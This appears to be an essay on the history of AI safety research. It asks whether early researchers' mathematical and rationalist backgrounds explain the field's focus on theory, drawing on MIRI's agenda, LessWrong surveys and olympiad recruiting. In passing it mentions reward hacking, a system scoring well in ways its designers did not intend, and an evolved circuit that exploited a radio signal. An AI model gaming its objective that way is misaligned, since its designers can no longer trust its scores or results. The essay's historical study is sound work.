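# Did the mathematical and rationalist backgrounds of early AI safety researchers cause their focus on theory?

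## Three explanations for the early focus on theory

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One branch of it began around 2000 out of a worry that machines far more capable than people might pursue goals their makers never intended, and that nobody might be able to stop them. For roughly fifteen years very few people worked on this problem, and in the early 2010s they mostly produced mathematics and philosophy. They proved theorems about how a rational agent should reason and wrote essays about what goals such an agent would have. They ran few experiments in machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs improve from data or from trial and error, even though it was advancing fast and led to today's AI systems.

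A common explanation is that early AI safety researchers focused on theory because it was what they could do. The community recruited through rationalist writing, mathematics competitions and philosophy. If this explanation is right, recruits with different backgrounds would have produced different research. But two other explanations fit the same broad facts, and neither gives the recruits' training much of a role.

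### The institutions

The oldest of the organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, meaning one whose goals would stay good for humans no matter how often it rewrote itself. It took its current name in early 2013.

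Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a web forum about clear thinking, and wrote the Sequences, the long series of essays it was built around. The people who gathered around these writings call themselves rationalists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit his writings on AI risk and his serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) with helping bring them into the field. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, began as MIRI's own training programme and was a separate organisation by the time MIRI (2013) published its strategy for that year.

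The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and staffed it with people from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. It closed in April 2024. FHI had early ties to the rationalists. It started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong grew out of that blog (Sandberg 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*).

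Safety work spread to universities and AI companies from about 2015. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark. OpenAI launched at the end of that year with safety among its stated concerns, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in August 2016. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also came out in 2016, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes it as the step that turned philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. One of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

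### What theory-first work was

A theory-first portfolio is research that consists mostly of mathematics and conceptual analysis, with few experiments on learning systems. MIRI's research agenda is the clearest example. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* devotes most of its space to four topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself). This kind of work is now called "agent foundations".

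An essay in which MIRI explained its approach gives an example of such research. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants to program it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The program must model the world, predict what would follow from each possible action, and pick the action whose predicted future contains the most diamond. With unlimited computing power, it could build the model by treating every possible short program as a hypothesis about its observations, discarding those that fail to match, and favouring the simplest of the rest. But each remaining hypothesis is a black box that outputs predicted observations, and no part of it is labelled "carbon atom". Nobody knew how to write a model in which the program could find the diamond, or how it could keep identifying carbon after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Researchers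 work on this problem with pen and paper, and a solution would be a definition or a proof.

The same essay gives a good example of the other way of working. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that keeps and varies the candidates that score best, to design an oscillating circuit on a physical circuit board. One of its solutions made no use of the built-in capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it turned the board's tracks into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The researchers learned this by running a system and looking at what it did, and they could then have moved the computer away or changed the board and run the search again.

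MIRI drew a theorist's conclusion from the result, that testing alone cannot establish that a powerful search process is safe. If the researchers had tested their method only in a simulation that left out radio signals, they would have missed the problem. MIRI's inference is fair, but an experimenter could just as fairly answer that nobody predicted the radio by reasoning alone.

Much of this theory concerned one kind of object, the idealized agent, and the tool for describing it was the utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how good the agent takes it to be. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action:

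EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

A delivery robot might value a parcel delivered on time at 10, a late one at 3 and a broken one at −50. On the fast road, it has a 90% chance of delivering on time and a 10% chance of breaking the parcel, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. On the slow road, it always delivers late, which gives 3, so it takes the fast road. If its designer had set the value of a broken parcel at −70, the fast road's expected utility would be 2 and the robot would take the slow road. Anything the utility function omits, such as a pedestrian, has no effect on the robot's choice. An idealized agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and in the purest versions it has unlimited computing power. The best known of these is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that learns by the exhaustive hypothesis-testing described above.

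Representation theorems, the most famous by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, are the reason for taking such agents seriously. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of axioms (for example, that it never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A), then it acts *as if* it maximized the expected value of some utility function. The theorems do not establish that a given machine will satisfy the axioms, and much of the later disagreement is about whether it will.

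### Supply, framing and strategy

The supply explanation is that the community did theory because the people available to it were trained for theory. Someone who has spent years on proofs and thought experiments will notice the parts of a problem that suit those methods, and will do poor work for a while at anything else. The stronger version of this explanation is about what these people were able to do, and the weaker version is about what they liked doing. Holly Elmore gave something like the weaker version in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of conversations with 17 safety experts. She said people talked themselves into believing that the best way to save the world was the work they happened to enjoy. She was criticizing the neglect of public policy, not of experiments, but a mathematician choosing between proving a theorem and training a model would face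 the same temptation. An obvious objection to the stronger version is that people can learn machine learning, and a mathematician can learn it faster than most.

The framing explanation is that early researchers focused on theory because of how they pictured advanced AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, traditionally assumed that advanced AI would act as an expected utility maximizer. Many of them therefore framed their task as making a utility maximizer safe, or finding the right function for it to maximize. Someone who pictures AI this way has little reason to experiment on a small neural network, because they are studying an ideal that no existing program resembles and whose properties follow from axioms.

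Critics have attacked the picture of AI as a utility-maximizing agent for years. Eric Drexler, who joined FHI in 2011, argued in 2019 that much useful AI need not be an agent with goals at all, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still asks the field to take the weaknesses of utility maximization seriously. Two of McLean's interviewees faulted MIRI for relying too much on idealized models such as AIXI, though nobody from MIRI was available to reply. These criticisms bear on whether the picture was right, but they don't settle whether it caused the neglect of experiments, and there is reason to doubt that it did. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls expected utility maximization the standard assumption about rational agents in the machine learning literature too, and machine learning is a heavily experimental field. Shane Legg, who worked with Hutter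 on the theory of idealized agents, went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, and its founders cited the completion of his thesis as one of four signs that the time had come for practical work. The picture therefore can't explain the early focus on theory without some further factor.

According to the strategy explanation, people chose theory after weighing what they could learn, fund and publish at the time. MIRI looked for problems that would remain unsolved even if the task were far simpler, and kept those that were tractable, neglected by mainstream AI research, and too critical to hand over to a machine. It defended this approach with an example from chess. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could play perfect chess given unlimited time, and by MIRI's count it took another forty-six years for a machine to beat the world champion. MIRI argued that someone who could not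 have written Shannon's paper was not ready to build that machine, and that safety researchers did not yet have the equivalent of Shannon's paper. Evan Hubinger, another of McLean's interviewees, defended MIRI on the simpler ground that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on when researchers did this work.

Hubinger's point is persuasive for 2012. It is less so for later years, because he dated the change to only three or four years before an interview held in 2023 or early 2024, and FHI researchers were already publishing on reinforcement learning with a human in the loop in 2017. MIRI's filter has a different weakness, because by "tractable" MIRI meant that its researchers could do productive *mathematical* work on the problem at the time. Experimenters applying the same test to their own skills would have chosen other problems. MIRI's strategy may have been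 deliberate and still have depended on the skills of the researchers it had. The same may be true of its 2013 plan, which cites comparative advantage.

### How the explanations combine

A chain with four links helps to keep the accounts apart:

ideas → recruitment → skills → choice of problems

In the supply explanation, essays about rationality and superintelligence attract a certain readership, some of those readers become researchers, and they pick problems that suit them. In the framing explanation, the ideas directly influence the choice of problems, whoever is choosing. In the strategic explanation, the state of the technology, the money available and the practices of journals influence that choice. The choice of problems also affects who joins the field. When an institute publishes open mathematical problems, the people who write in are mathematicians, and their arrival makes it easier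 to find people to work on the next mathematical problem.

These explanations are compatible, and all of them probably hold to some degree. They are hard to separate because Yudkowsky's preferences alone could have produced the whole pattern. He wrote the essays and the novel that drew people in and, by MIRI's account, did more than anyone else to develop the technical theory. As early as 2003 he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* attributes the field's shared outlook partly to how few people first drew attention to the problem. If a founder likes logic and decision theory, his writing will appeal to readers who like them, and his institute will work on them. The institute will then have mathematical recruits and a mathematical agenda even if the recruits' training had no effect on the agenda. The number of mathematicians at MIRI therefore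 cannot by itself confirm the supply explanation.

What can help is evidence on which the accounts part company.

| | Supply | Framing | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first, the agenda or the recruits? | The recruits. The agenda takes shape around their skills and shifts when the intake shifts. | The agenda. The picture of the agent is in place before most recruits arrive. | The agenda. Leaders weigh the options, then look for people who can carry out the choice. |
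| What did people with machine learning training do once persuaded of the risk? | Experiments, from the start. | Theory, for as long as they accepted the picture of the idealized agent. | Mostly theory while experiments could teach little, then experiments. |
| What did mathematicians do once experiments became easy? | Most stayed with theory or left the field. | They stayed with theory unless they gave up the picture. | They moved to experiments and retrained where they had to. |

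The middle row gives the clearest test because it holds the concern about AI fixed and varies the training, but it has the fewest cases from the early 2010s. The bottom row has more cases but is easier to misread. A mathematician who retrained in 2020 shows that the barrier could be overcome by then, when courses and tools were plentiful, but it may have been higher in 2011. The top row cannot settle the question alone, since an agenda that predates the recruits could still have survived because of them.

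### The boundary of the community

These explanations all depend on who counts as an early AI safety researcher. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping communities have merged into one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. That may describe the field in the 2020s, but applying it to 2012 lumps together groups that did theory for different reasons and some that did not mainly do theory.

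Only MIRI's focus on theory is beyond dispute, but MIRI selected its researchers for skill in mathematics and computer science, so their skills were partly a result of its plans. Sandberg recalls that in the early years FHI's members felt strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would recognise, and that outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels. As an institute inside a philosophy faculty, FHI would have produced a good deal of philosophy even without LessWrong.

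The early focus on theory is less clear if we include everyone who worried about advanced AI. Legg, who by McLean's account was largely motivated by safety, was helping to run a company that trained learning systems. Russell, who gave the keynote at a conference FHI hosted in September 2013, was an established computer scientist. Both had the relevant training. The claim about backgrounds is worth testing on a narrower group, made up of MIRI's researchers and close collaborators, the people at FHI who worked on AI, and people who wrote technical posts on LessWrong, from about 2010 to 2015.

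## How rationalist writing and philosophy brought people in

Many of these people began as readers. They came across a novel, an essay or a philosophical argument, read more and met others who had read the same things. Most stopped somewhere along the way, and only a few took up research. Those few may not have resembled the rest, which matters for any claim about what the community was able to do.

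### From reader to researcher

In Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry tries to discover the rules of magic by making hypotheses and testing them. Yudkowsky published the book in instalments under the pen name "Less Wrong", so readers who wanted more like it could easily find the forum. In LessWrong's own community surveys, 18% of respondents in 2011 said they had come to the forum through the novel, rising to 26% in 2014. Over the same period, the share who had been around since Overcoming Bias, LessWrong's predecessor, fell from 28% to 14%.

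On the forum the student finds the Sequences, though only about a quarter of respondents in each survey had read all or nearly all of them. Many people only read. In 2013 about half of respondents had never written a post or a comment, 28% had been to a local meetup, and 10% went regularly. Of the 1,636 respondents, 105 (6%) had attended a full CFAR workshop.

A CFAR workshop for general readers lasted a few days and taught techniques for planning, forming accurate beliefs and acting on them. It didn't teach AI safety, but CFAR had grown out of MIRI, so a participant who worried about AI could meet people there who knew MIRI's researchers. MIRI also brought people in more directly by inviting readers to Berkeley as visiting fellows for some weeks or months. The next step was a research post, but MIRI had only six research fellows when CFAR compiled case studies of its effect on the field.

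According to those case studies, most of MIRI's staff had attended a workshop, and many gave CFAR some credit for their path to MIRI. But CFAR was arguing for its own usefulness, and some staff may have attended only after MIRI hired them. A comparison in CFAR's impact report for 2017 is more informative. CFAR scored how much its programmes had raised each participant's expected effect on the world, from 0.1 for a small increase to 10 for a very large one. Its special programmes on AI, including one for machine learning researchers, produced increases about 3.3 times as large as the ordinary workshops did. Increases also tended to be larger for people who already had ties to the rationalists or to effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The general workshop may therefore have sped up people already on their way to becoming researchers more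 than it created new ones.

### What the writing taught

A reader of the Sequences learned to treat a belief as a probability and to change it by a definite amount when evidence came in. The rule for doing so is Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. Suppose 1% of people have an illness, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90 in 585 chance of being ill, or about 15%, which is much lower than most people guess.

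The forum's other major interest was decision theory, which readers mostly learned through thought experiments. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time sets out two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. If we use dollars as utilities, the expected value of taking only the opaque box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, so whatever they hold, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. People disagree about whether a choice should count as evidence about what is in the opaque box when it can't affect what is there.

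Among LessWrong survey respondents who picked a side on Newcomb's problem in 2012 and 2013, about nine in ten would take only the opaque box. The puzzle was also directly useful for thinking about AI, because a program whose code others can read is in much the same position as the player. MIRI's researchers later treated such puzzles as mathematics.

The writing left out almost everything a person needs to run an experiment in machine learning. The Sequences say a good deal about experiments in psychology, and Yudkowsky urged readers to let evidence change their minds. But a reader could finish the Sequences without having prepared a dataset, trained a model, or found out that an impressive result came from a bug. People learn these skills mainly by practising them, often next to someone who already has them, rather than by reading essays.

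Reading about probability did not guarantee skill in using it either. In 2012 the survey organisers asked respondents what year Thomas Bayes was born and how confident they were in their answer, counting answers within 20 years as correct. Those who were about 50% confident were right only 17% of the time, and long-standing, active members did about as badly as the rest. One question about a date is a weak test, and respondents had been somewhat underconfident on a similar question the year before. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who knew the theory could apply it.

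Readers of Yudkowsky's essays absorbed a picture of a rational mind as something close to the idealized agent, and they already had this picture in mind when they later wondered about advanced AI. The essays could therefore draw people towards theory whatever they had studied. A programmer who had read them might approach MIRI's problems with the same assumptions as a logician.

### Who read LessWrong

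Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the forum's best known writers, ran the surveys of 2011 to 2014. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey* lists the turnouts: 1,090 people in 2011, 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in the survey reported in January 2014, 1,503 a year later, and 3,083 in 2016. For the three surveys with comparable categories, respondents gave these professions:

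| Profession | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical computing | 29.0% | 30.9% | 31.7% |
| Academic computing other than AI | 6.1% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| AI | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Philosophy | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.4% |

The 2011 respondents included 366 computer scientists, 43 people in AI, 39 philosophers and only 15 mathematicians, compared with 109 mathematicians in 2012. The number of mathematicians can hardly have grown that much in a year. Many mathematicians probably counted themselves among the 174 people in the "hard sciences" in 2011. That group and the mathematicians together made up about 17% of respondents, close to the roughly 16% in mathematics, physics and the other hard sciences in 2012.

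The 2016 survey is a poor guide to the earlier readership. By then many members had moved to other blogs and social media, and the organisers tried to reach this "diaspora" as well as the forum. Women's share rose from 12% in 2014 to 16% in 2016, and *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis*, a write-up of the results, gives the wider sample as a possible reason. The wider sample could also have changed the mix of professions.

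In every year from 2012 to 2014, practical computing had more than three times as many people as mathematics and roughly ten times as many as philosophy. These figures count against the simple explanation that the makeup of the readership set the research agenda. A working programmer in 2012 might not have known how to train a neural network, but could write and debug the code and was closer to knowing how than a philosopher was. If the explanation were right, we would expect the research to have involved much more software and much less logic.

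There are two reasons for caution. First, respondents reported their own professions, and the categories are loose. "Practical computing" includes people who built websites or maintained databases, and the 40 or so people a year who listed AI may have ranged from laboratory researchers to enthusiasts with their own theories of intelligence. Possibly few of them had machine learning expertise, meaning a research degree, published papers or professional work in training learning systems. Second, respondents were mostly young and had little research training in any subject. About four in ten were students, and only 6 or 7% had a PhD.

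That second point suggests a more plausible supply explanation. The community had plenty of people who might have learned to run experiments, but perhaps very few who could have taught them. A self-taught mathematician can make some progress on an open problem with a textbook and someone to write to, but a programmer who wants to do experimental research needs someone who can tell them which experiments are worth running and whether the results mean anything. In 2012, the people who could do that were probably at universities and hadn't heard of MIRI. This explanation can't be tested with the surveys, which had no questions about who could supervise whom.

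The surveys do show that readers and researchers were very different groups. Between 13% and 17% of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the catastrophe most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, while engineered pandemics were the most common choice every year. In the 2012, 2013 and 2014 surveys, at least three quarters of those who answered the question about donations to MIRI and CFAR had given nothing. In 2014, respondents rated MIRI's mission at 3.9 out of 5 on average and its effectiveness at 3.2, so they were sympathetic, but they weren't a group of people ready to start doing research.

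The 2014 survey alone reached 121 mathematicians and 477 people in practical computing from this readership. MIRI had fewer than ten research posts at about that time, so either group could have filled them many times over, at least by headcount. Mathematicians must therefore have predominated among MIRI's researchers either because they were keener to apply or because MIRI preferred them. If MIRI preferred them, its agenda was already influencing whom it hired. If they were keener, the supply explanation still holds, but as a claim about who volunteered rather than who was available.

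LessWrong's readership had an unusual number of mathematicians, at 8 or 9% of respondents, although the site wasn't aimed at them. Others deliberately approached mathematically gifted students by giving free copies of HPMOR to olympiad contestants and running a summer camp called SPARC.

### A survey of people who stayed

The LessWrong surveys cover a great many readers but very few people who became researchers. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much of the field, surveyed people who were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future, often by preventing human extinction. It asked advisers in each field to name people with promising careers who had come to their notice since mid-2017, then invited 242 of them and offered each $200. The questionnaire probably took about three hours, and 217 people completed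 it.

Open Philanthropy reports that 39% of these people had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top fifteen universities. It also reports that 68% had studied a STEM subject (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) at some point, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. The 68% figure doesn't show that the field attracted mathematicians, because it also includes people who studied biology or computer science, such as biologists working on pandemics and programmers at AI companies.

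Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered the ideas at a median age of 20, and the median year was 2015. Open Philanthropy counted effective altruism, rationality and Bostrom's work on extinction risks as one cluster of ideas. Just over a third of respondents had help from someone they knew, but no individual had introduced more than two of them. A larger share had come through LessWrong or HPMOR than in a broader survey of effective altruists from the same year as Open Philanthropy's.

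The age matters because it affects which choices recruits still had to make. A person of 20 has usually chosen an undergraduate subject but not a doctorate. Many respondents told Open Philanthropy that they wished they had heard of effective altruism before university, because it would have affected what they studied. Their training came before the ideas, as the supply explanation requires. But many of those who went on to a doctorate probably already knew the ideas when they chose it, and could have picked a topic to suit the field. By 2015 that topic could easily have been machine learning.

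Eli Rose, who ran the survey with his colleague Claire Zabel, also tried to find out what had influenced people most. Respondents first described in their own words what had increased the good they expected to do in the world, and chose the four most important factors. Later they rated how much each of 34 organisations, works and forums had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Singer among the influences that did well however he measured them. The same group included FHI, local and university effective altruism groups, and two of the movement's organisations, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second tier with OpenAI, because they ranked near the top on some measures and much lower on others.

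A place in the top tier is limited evidence of influence. Written works received only 20 to 30% of the credit that respondents divided among the listed items, while organisations received 60 to 70%. Even the strong influences mattered to few respondents. Open Philanthropy notes that fewer than 8% of respondents put FHI among the four main factors in their lives, yet FHI came fifth on that measure before weighting. People's answers also changed with the question. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth chose an item from the list as a top influence over one they had earlier named, unprompted, as a main factor.

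The survey has more serious problems as evidence about the early 2010s. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018, when experimental safety work was already under way. It covered all longtermist work, including biosecurity and movement-building, so a biosecurity researcher inspired by Yudkowsky raises his score as much as an AI researcher does. Rose also points out that it captured very little about people who started on this path and left, or who might have joined in other circumstances.

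Ten of the 34 listed items had links to the rationalists, and these tended to draw more negative reactions than the others, even from people who had stayed. If the writing style put off machine learning researchers in particular, it would have unintentionally reduced the number of experimenters. We can't tell whether that happened, because the survey covered only people who stayed.

### Philosophy as a route of its own

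Some people came to AI safety through moral philosophy and may not have read LessWrong until later, if ever. They usually started with the philosopher Peter Singer. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Singer describes a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in, even if it means muddying their clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people should also save strangers abroad when they can do so with little sacrifice.

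Effective altruists took this argument further. If distance in space doesn't matter, perhaps distance in time doesn't either, and people who will live centuries from now count as much as people alive today. Because there could be vastly more of them, even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction could be worth more than most ordinary charity. Bostrom supplied much of this reasoning, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he argued that advanced AI was one of the gravest risks. Many people reject some step of the argument. Those who accept all of it have a strong reason to work on AI safety, but they don't learn from it how AI systems work.

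About 4% of Open Philanthropy's respondents, or roughly nine people, first met the ideas in a university class. All but one of those classes were in philosophy, and the other was in computer science. Singer's course at Princeton accounted for two of the nine. By contrast, only one respondent to LessWrong's 2011 survey and one to its 2013 survey had reached the forum through a course, though nine people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

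Classes introduced more respondents to the ideas than Bostrom's writings did. This surprised Rose because Bostrom ranked highly as an influence overall. The most likely explanation is that people tended to read Bostrom after something else had interested them in the subject. Some also encountered his arguments second-hand. For example, several respondents were introduced to the ideas by the popular blog Wait But Why, which published a post about superintelligence that drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

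Singer and Bostrom would have influenced a recruit's choice of research differently. Singer's argument is about what people owe to each other and assumes no particular picture of AI, so a computer scientist persuaded by it could go straight to experiments. *Superintelligence* mostly treats an advanced AI as an agent that pursues a final goal, and a reader persuaded by it would absorb that picture along with a motive to work on AI safety. Thirteen respondents said they found two sets of ideas independently, often rationality and effective altruism or Bostrom and effective altruism, and Rose suspects the true number was much higher. Respondents who had met several of these ideas would have had trouble saying which one led them to a given research problem.

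Unlike programmers, philosophers also had a respectable academic institution to go to in the early years. At FHI, a young philosopher could work on extinction risk without leaving the profession. Oxford was a popular choice for graduate study among Open Philanthropy's respondents, and Open Philanthropy thinks this is probably partly because of FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, a newer centre for research on how to do the most good. Students who went to Oxford for that reason chose their training to fit an existing research programme.

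## The search for young mathematicians: olympiads, camps and workshops

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers gathered in a house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Late that year the institute invited more people to come as visiting fellows. One reader asked on the forum why it was recruiting there, arguing that anyone who wanted to build a Friendly AI should recruit from Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the American military's research agency, rather than from a mostly amateur pool.

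Yudkowsky replied that these places were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted people who had done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or at programming olympiads, other young stars, and older ones with experience. "The professional skills I need don't exist," he wrote, so he looked for signs of talent and how fast a person could learn. He doubted that a job advertisement could find such people and thought LessWrong probably came closest to doing so.

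This exchange counts against the simplest supply explanation, that the institute had no engineers because its writing happened not to attract any. A reader suggested engineers, and Yudkowsky turned the suggestion down. He said in the same discussion that writing code was easy and the hard part was knowing which code to write. But his list included programming contests and experienced people, so he wasn't asking only for pure mathematicians.

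The olympiads were also easier for the institute to reach than Google. A commenter who had been at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming equivalent of the IMO, thought that national training camps would be glad to have a guest lecturer and that the students would grasp the problem of Friendly AI in half an hour. The commenter expected Google to be harder, because its staff heard so many overblown claims that many would stop listening to anything that sounded futuristic. Someone from the institute replied that it knew former students of the American camps in mathematics and computing, but nobody from other countries' camps. The institute's search therefore depended partly on whom its members already knew.

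### Contest skill and research skill

The same commenter doubted that olympiads were the best place to look. While working on a doctorate, the commenter came to suspect that skill at small problems didn't necessarily carry over to AI research, which involves building a body of work, seeing analogies between theories and guessing which direction will produce results. The commenter had also met many people at Google who seemed as brilliant as the contestants.

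The IMO's format helps explain the worry. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) describes it as the most prominent international mathematics contest for secondary school students. Each country sends up to six students, who work alone on three new problems a day for two days. The problems cover algebra, number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and geometry. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42.

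Olympiad contestants, unlike researchers, know that every problem has a solution that someone can find in an afternoon without university mathematics. MIRI's work was even less like a contest, because its researchers often had to start with a vague worry about future machines and work out what the mathematical problem was, a skill that olympiads don't test.

Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, made a similar point at the 2001 IMO when he warned the contestants that the real challenges of mathematics were still ahead of them. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* quotes his lecture alongside another leading mathematician's remark that young people who are serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the olympiad.

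The olympiad coach Chen (2016) argued in *against the research vs olympiads mantra* that contests and research are related, because if they were totally different, relatively few contestants would go into research, but many do. This is weak evidence, because people can choose careers they aren't good at. Chen himself said that some contestants might drift into research because "the sign at the door said 'math'".

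Agarwal and Gaule cite their earlier work with Jiang, which found that olympiad medallists win about 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes, and win them at more than twenty times the rate of graduates of top universities. A difference that large suggests that contests measure something relevant to research.

The same figures also show that a medal is a limited guide. If one in 10,000 graduates of top universities wins such a prize, then at twenty times that rate only one medallist in 500 would win one. And if medallists hold 10% of the prizes, an institute that looked only for medallists would miss most of the people it wanted. These are also prizes in established sciences, where a young researcher has supervisors and recognised problems to work on, whereas MIRI could offer little of either.

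Medals reflect training as well as talent. Agarwal and Gaule ran a randomised trial with 620 students from 44 countries, all nominated by their national olympiad organisations. Some took an 18-week online course in combinatorics, and the others received equivalent materials to study alone. Assignment to the course raised final exam scores by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, and the estimated gain for students who stayed fully engaged was about 0.66. A student with good teachers nearby would therefore be more likely to win a medal than an equally gifted student without them.

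The trial's findings on persistence matter more for MIRI. About half of the students assigned to the course barely took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. The information the economists had about students beforehand explained only about a tenth of the variation in engagement. These were schoolchildren taking an optional course, so the comparison with researchers is loose. But work on MIRI's problems required years of effort with few deadlines and little outside recognition, and a contest result probably did little to predict who would keep going.

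### The recruiting plans of 2012

In June 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, turned the preference for contest talent into a plan. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he assumed that much of the work on Friendly AI would require new mathematics, so the institute was looking for people in mathematics and computer science, especially young people. He thought the young were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, had not yet settled into careers and competition for status, and were better at inventing new mathematics, an ability he believed declines with age.

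Only the claim about age and invention concerns mathematics. A 22-year-old programmer or a new doctoral student in machine learning would also have been open to strange ideas and free of career commitments. Muehlhauser could have preferred young people and still hired experimenters if he had thought the work needed experiments.

Readers questioned the claim about age, and the evidence was too mixed to support much of the plan. One asked whether the institute would turn away the mathematical physicist Edward Witten, then 60, and pointed out that Yudkowsky was already 32. Muehlhauser answered that the institute was aiming at young people but wasn't closed to older ones. Another reader cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, in which mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of the maximum. But the average quality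 of each contribution hardly changed with age, and people who had been unusually productive when young tended to remain so. The same reader then remembered once citing other studies, based on more recent data, that found middle-aged scientists to be the most productive.

Muehlhauser considered HPMOR one of the best tools for reaching such people because he believed a surprisingly large share of those in mathematics and computer science departments read it, though he gave no figures. He planned to print the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading departments, and to send bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection of essays. With more money, the institute could also sponsor the IMO and a programming contest for high school students, and build a network of mathematically gifted people who would hold arranged conversations with promising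 recruits. He also wanted to publish a list of open problems so that the mathematics might attract people who didn't care about AI risk.

In a companion post, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser said he hoped to end up with highly intelligent people who were especially skilled in mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level". They would also be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and so committed to reducing AI risk that neither a hedge fund nor Google could hire them away. He called them "superhero mathematicians" and admitted that the number who existed might be very close to zero.

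The institute would therefore have to create some. Muehlhauser thought mathematical ability was harder to change than the other qualities, so he proposed starting with people who already had it. The institute would teach them about AI risk and rationality, then concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. It would choose the most altruistic and reliable of those and try them out for three months before selecting a team.

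His list of main qualities didn't include experience building AI systems, even though he expected most of the team's work to concern the design of AI systems rather than the theory of friendliness. That expectation was one reason he wanted people who could keep secrets. He seems to have assumed that a sufficiently able mathematician could learn whatever else the work required. If he was right, the recruits' background wouldn't have prevented them from running experiments later. However, the plan included teaching them about AI risk and rationality but not how to train a system.

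### What readers made of the olympiad standard

One reader, who had won a medal at an international science olympiad, asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The reader had found the questions fairly easy and knew two teammates who went on to study medicine for the money. The reader also argued that many able people never entered or heard of such contests, and that fewer than 500 people a year would win medals. Muehlhauser replied that he had written about a *level* of ability and hadn't asked for the medal itself.

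Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist and research associate at the institute, defended the standard more carefully. He agreed that most people at that level had no medal and that some medallists weren't at that level. He called himself a very marginal medallist who could easily have missed out. But he thought that, before people began serious research, contests produced far fewer false positives than almost any other outward sign of ability. Another participant asked whether the institute's interest in the IMO came from knowing Christiano. Someone from the institute answered, "No, we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul," which fits what Yudkowsky had written in 2009.

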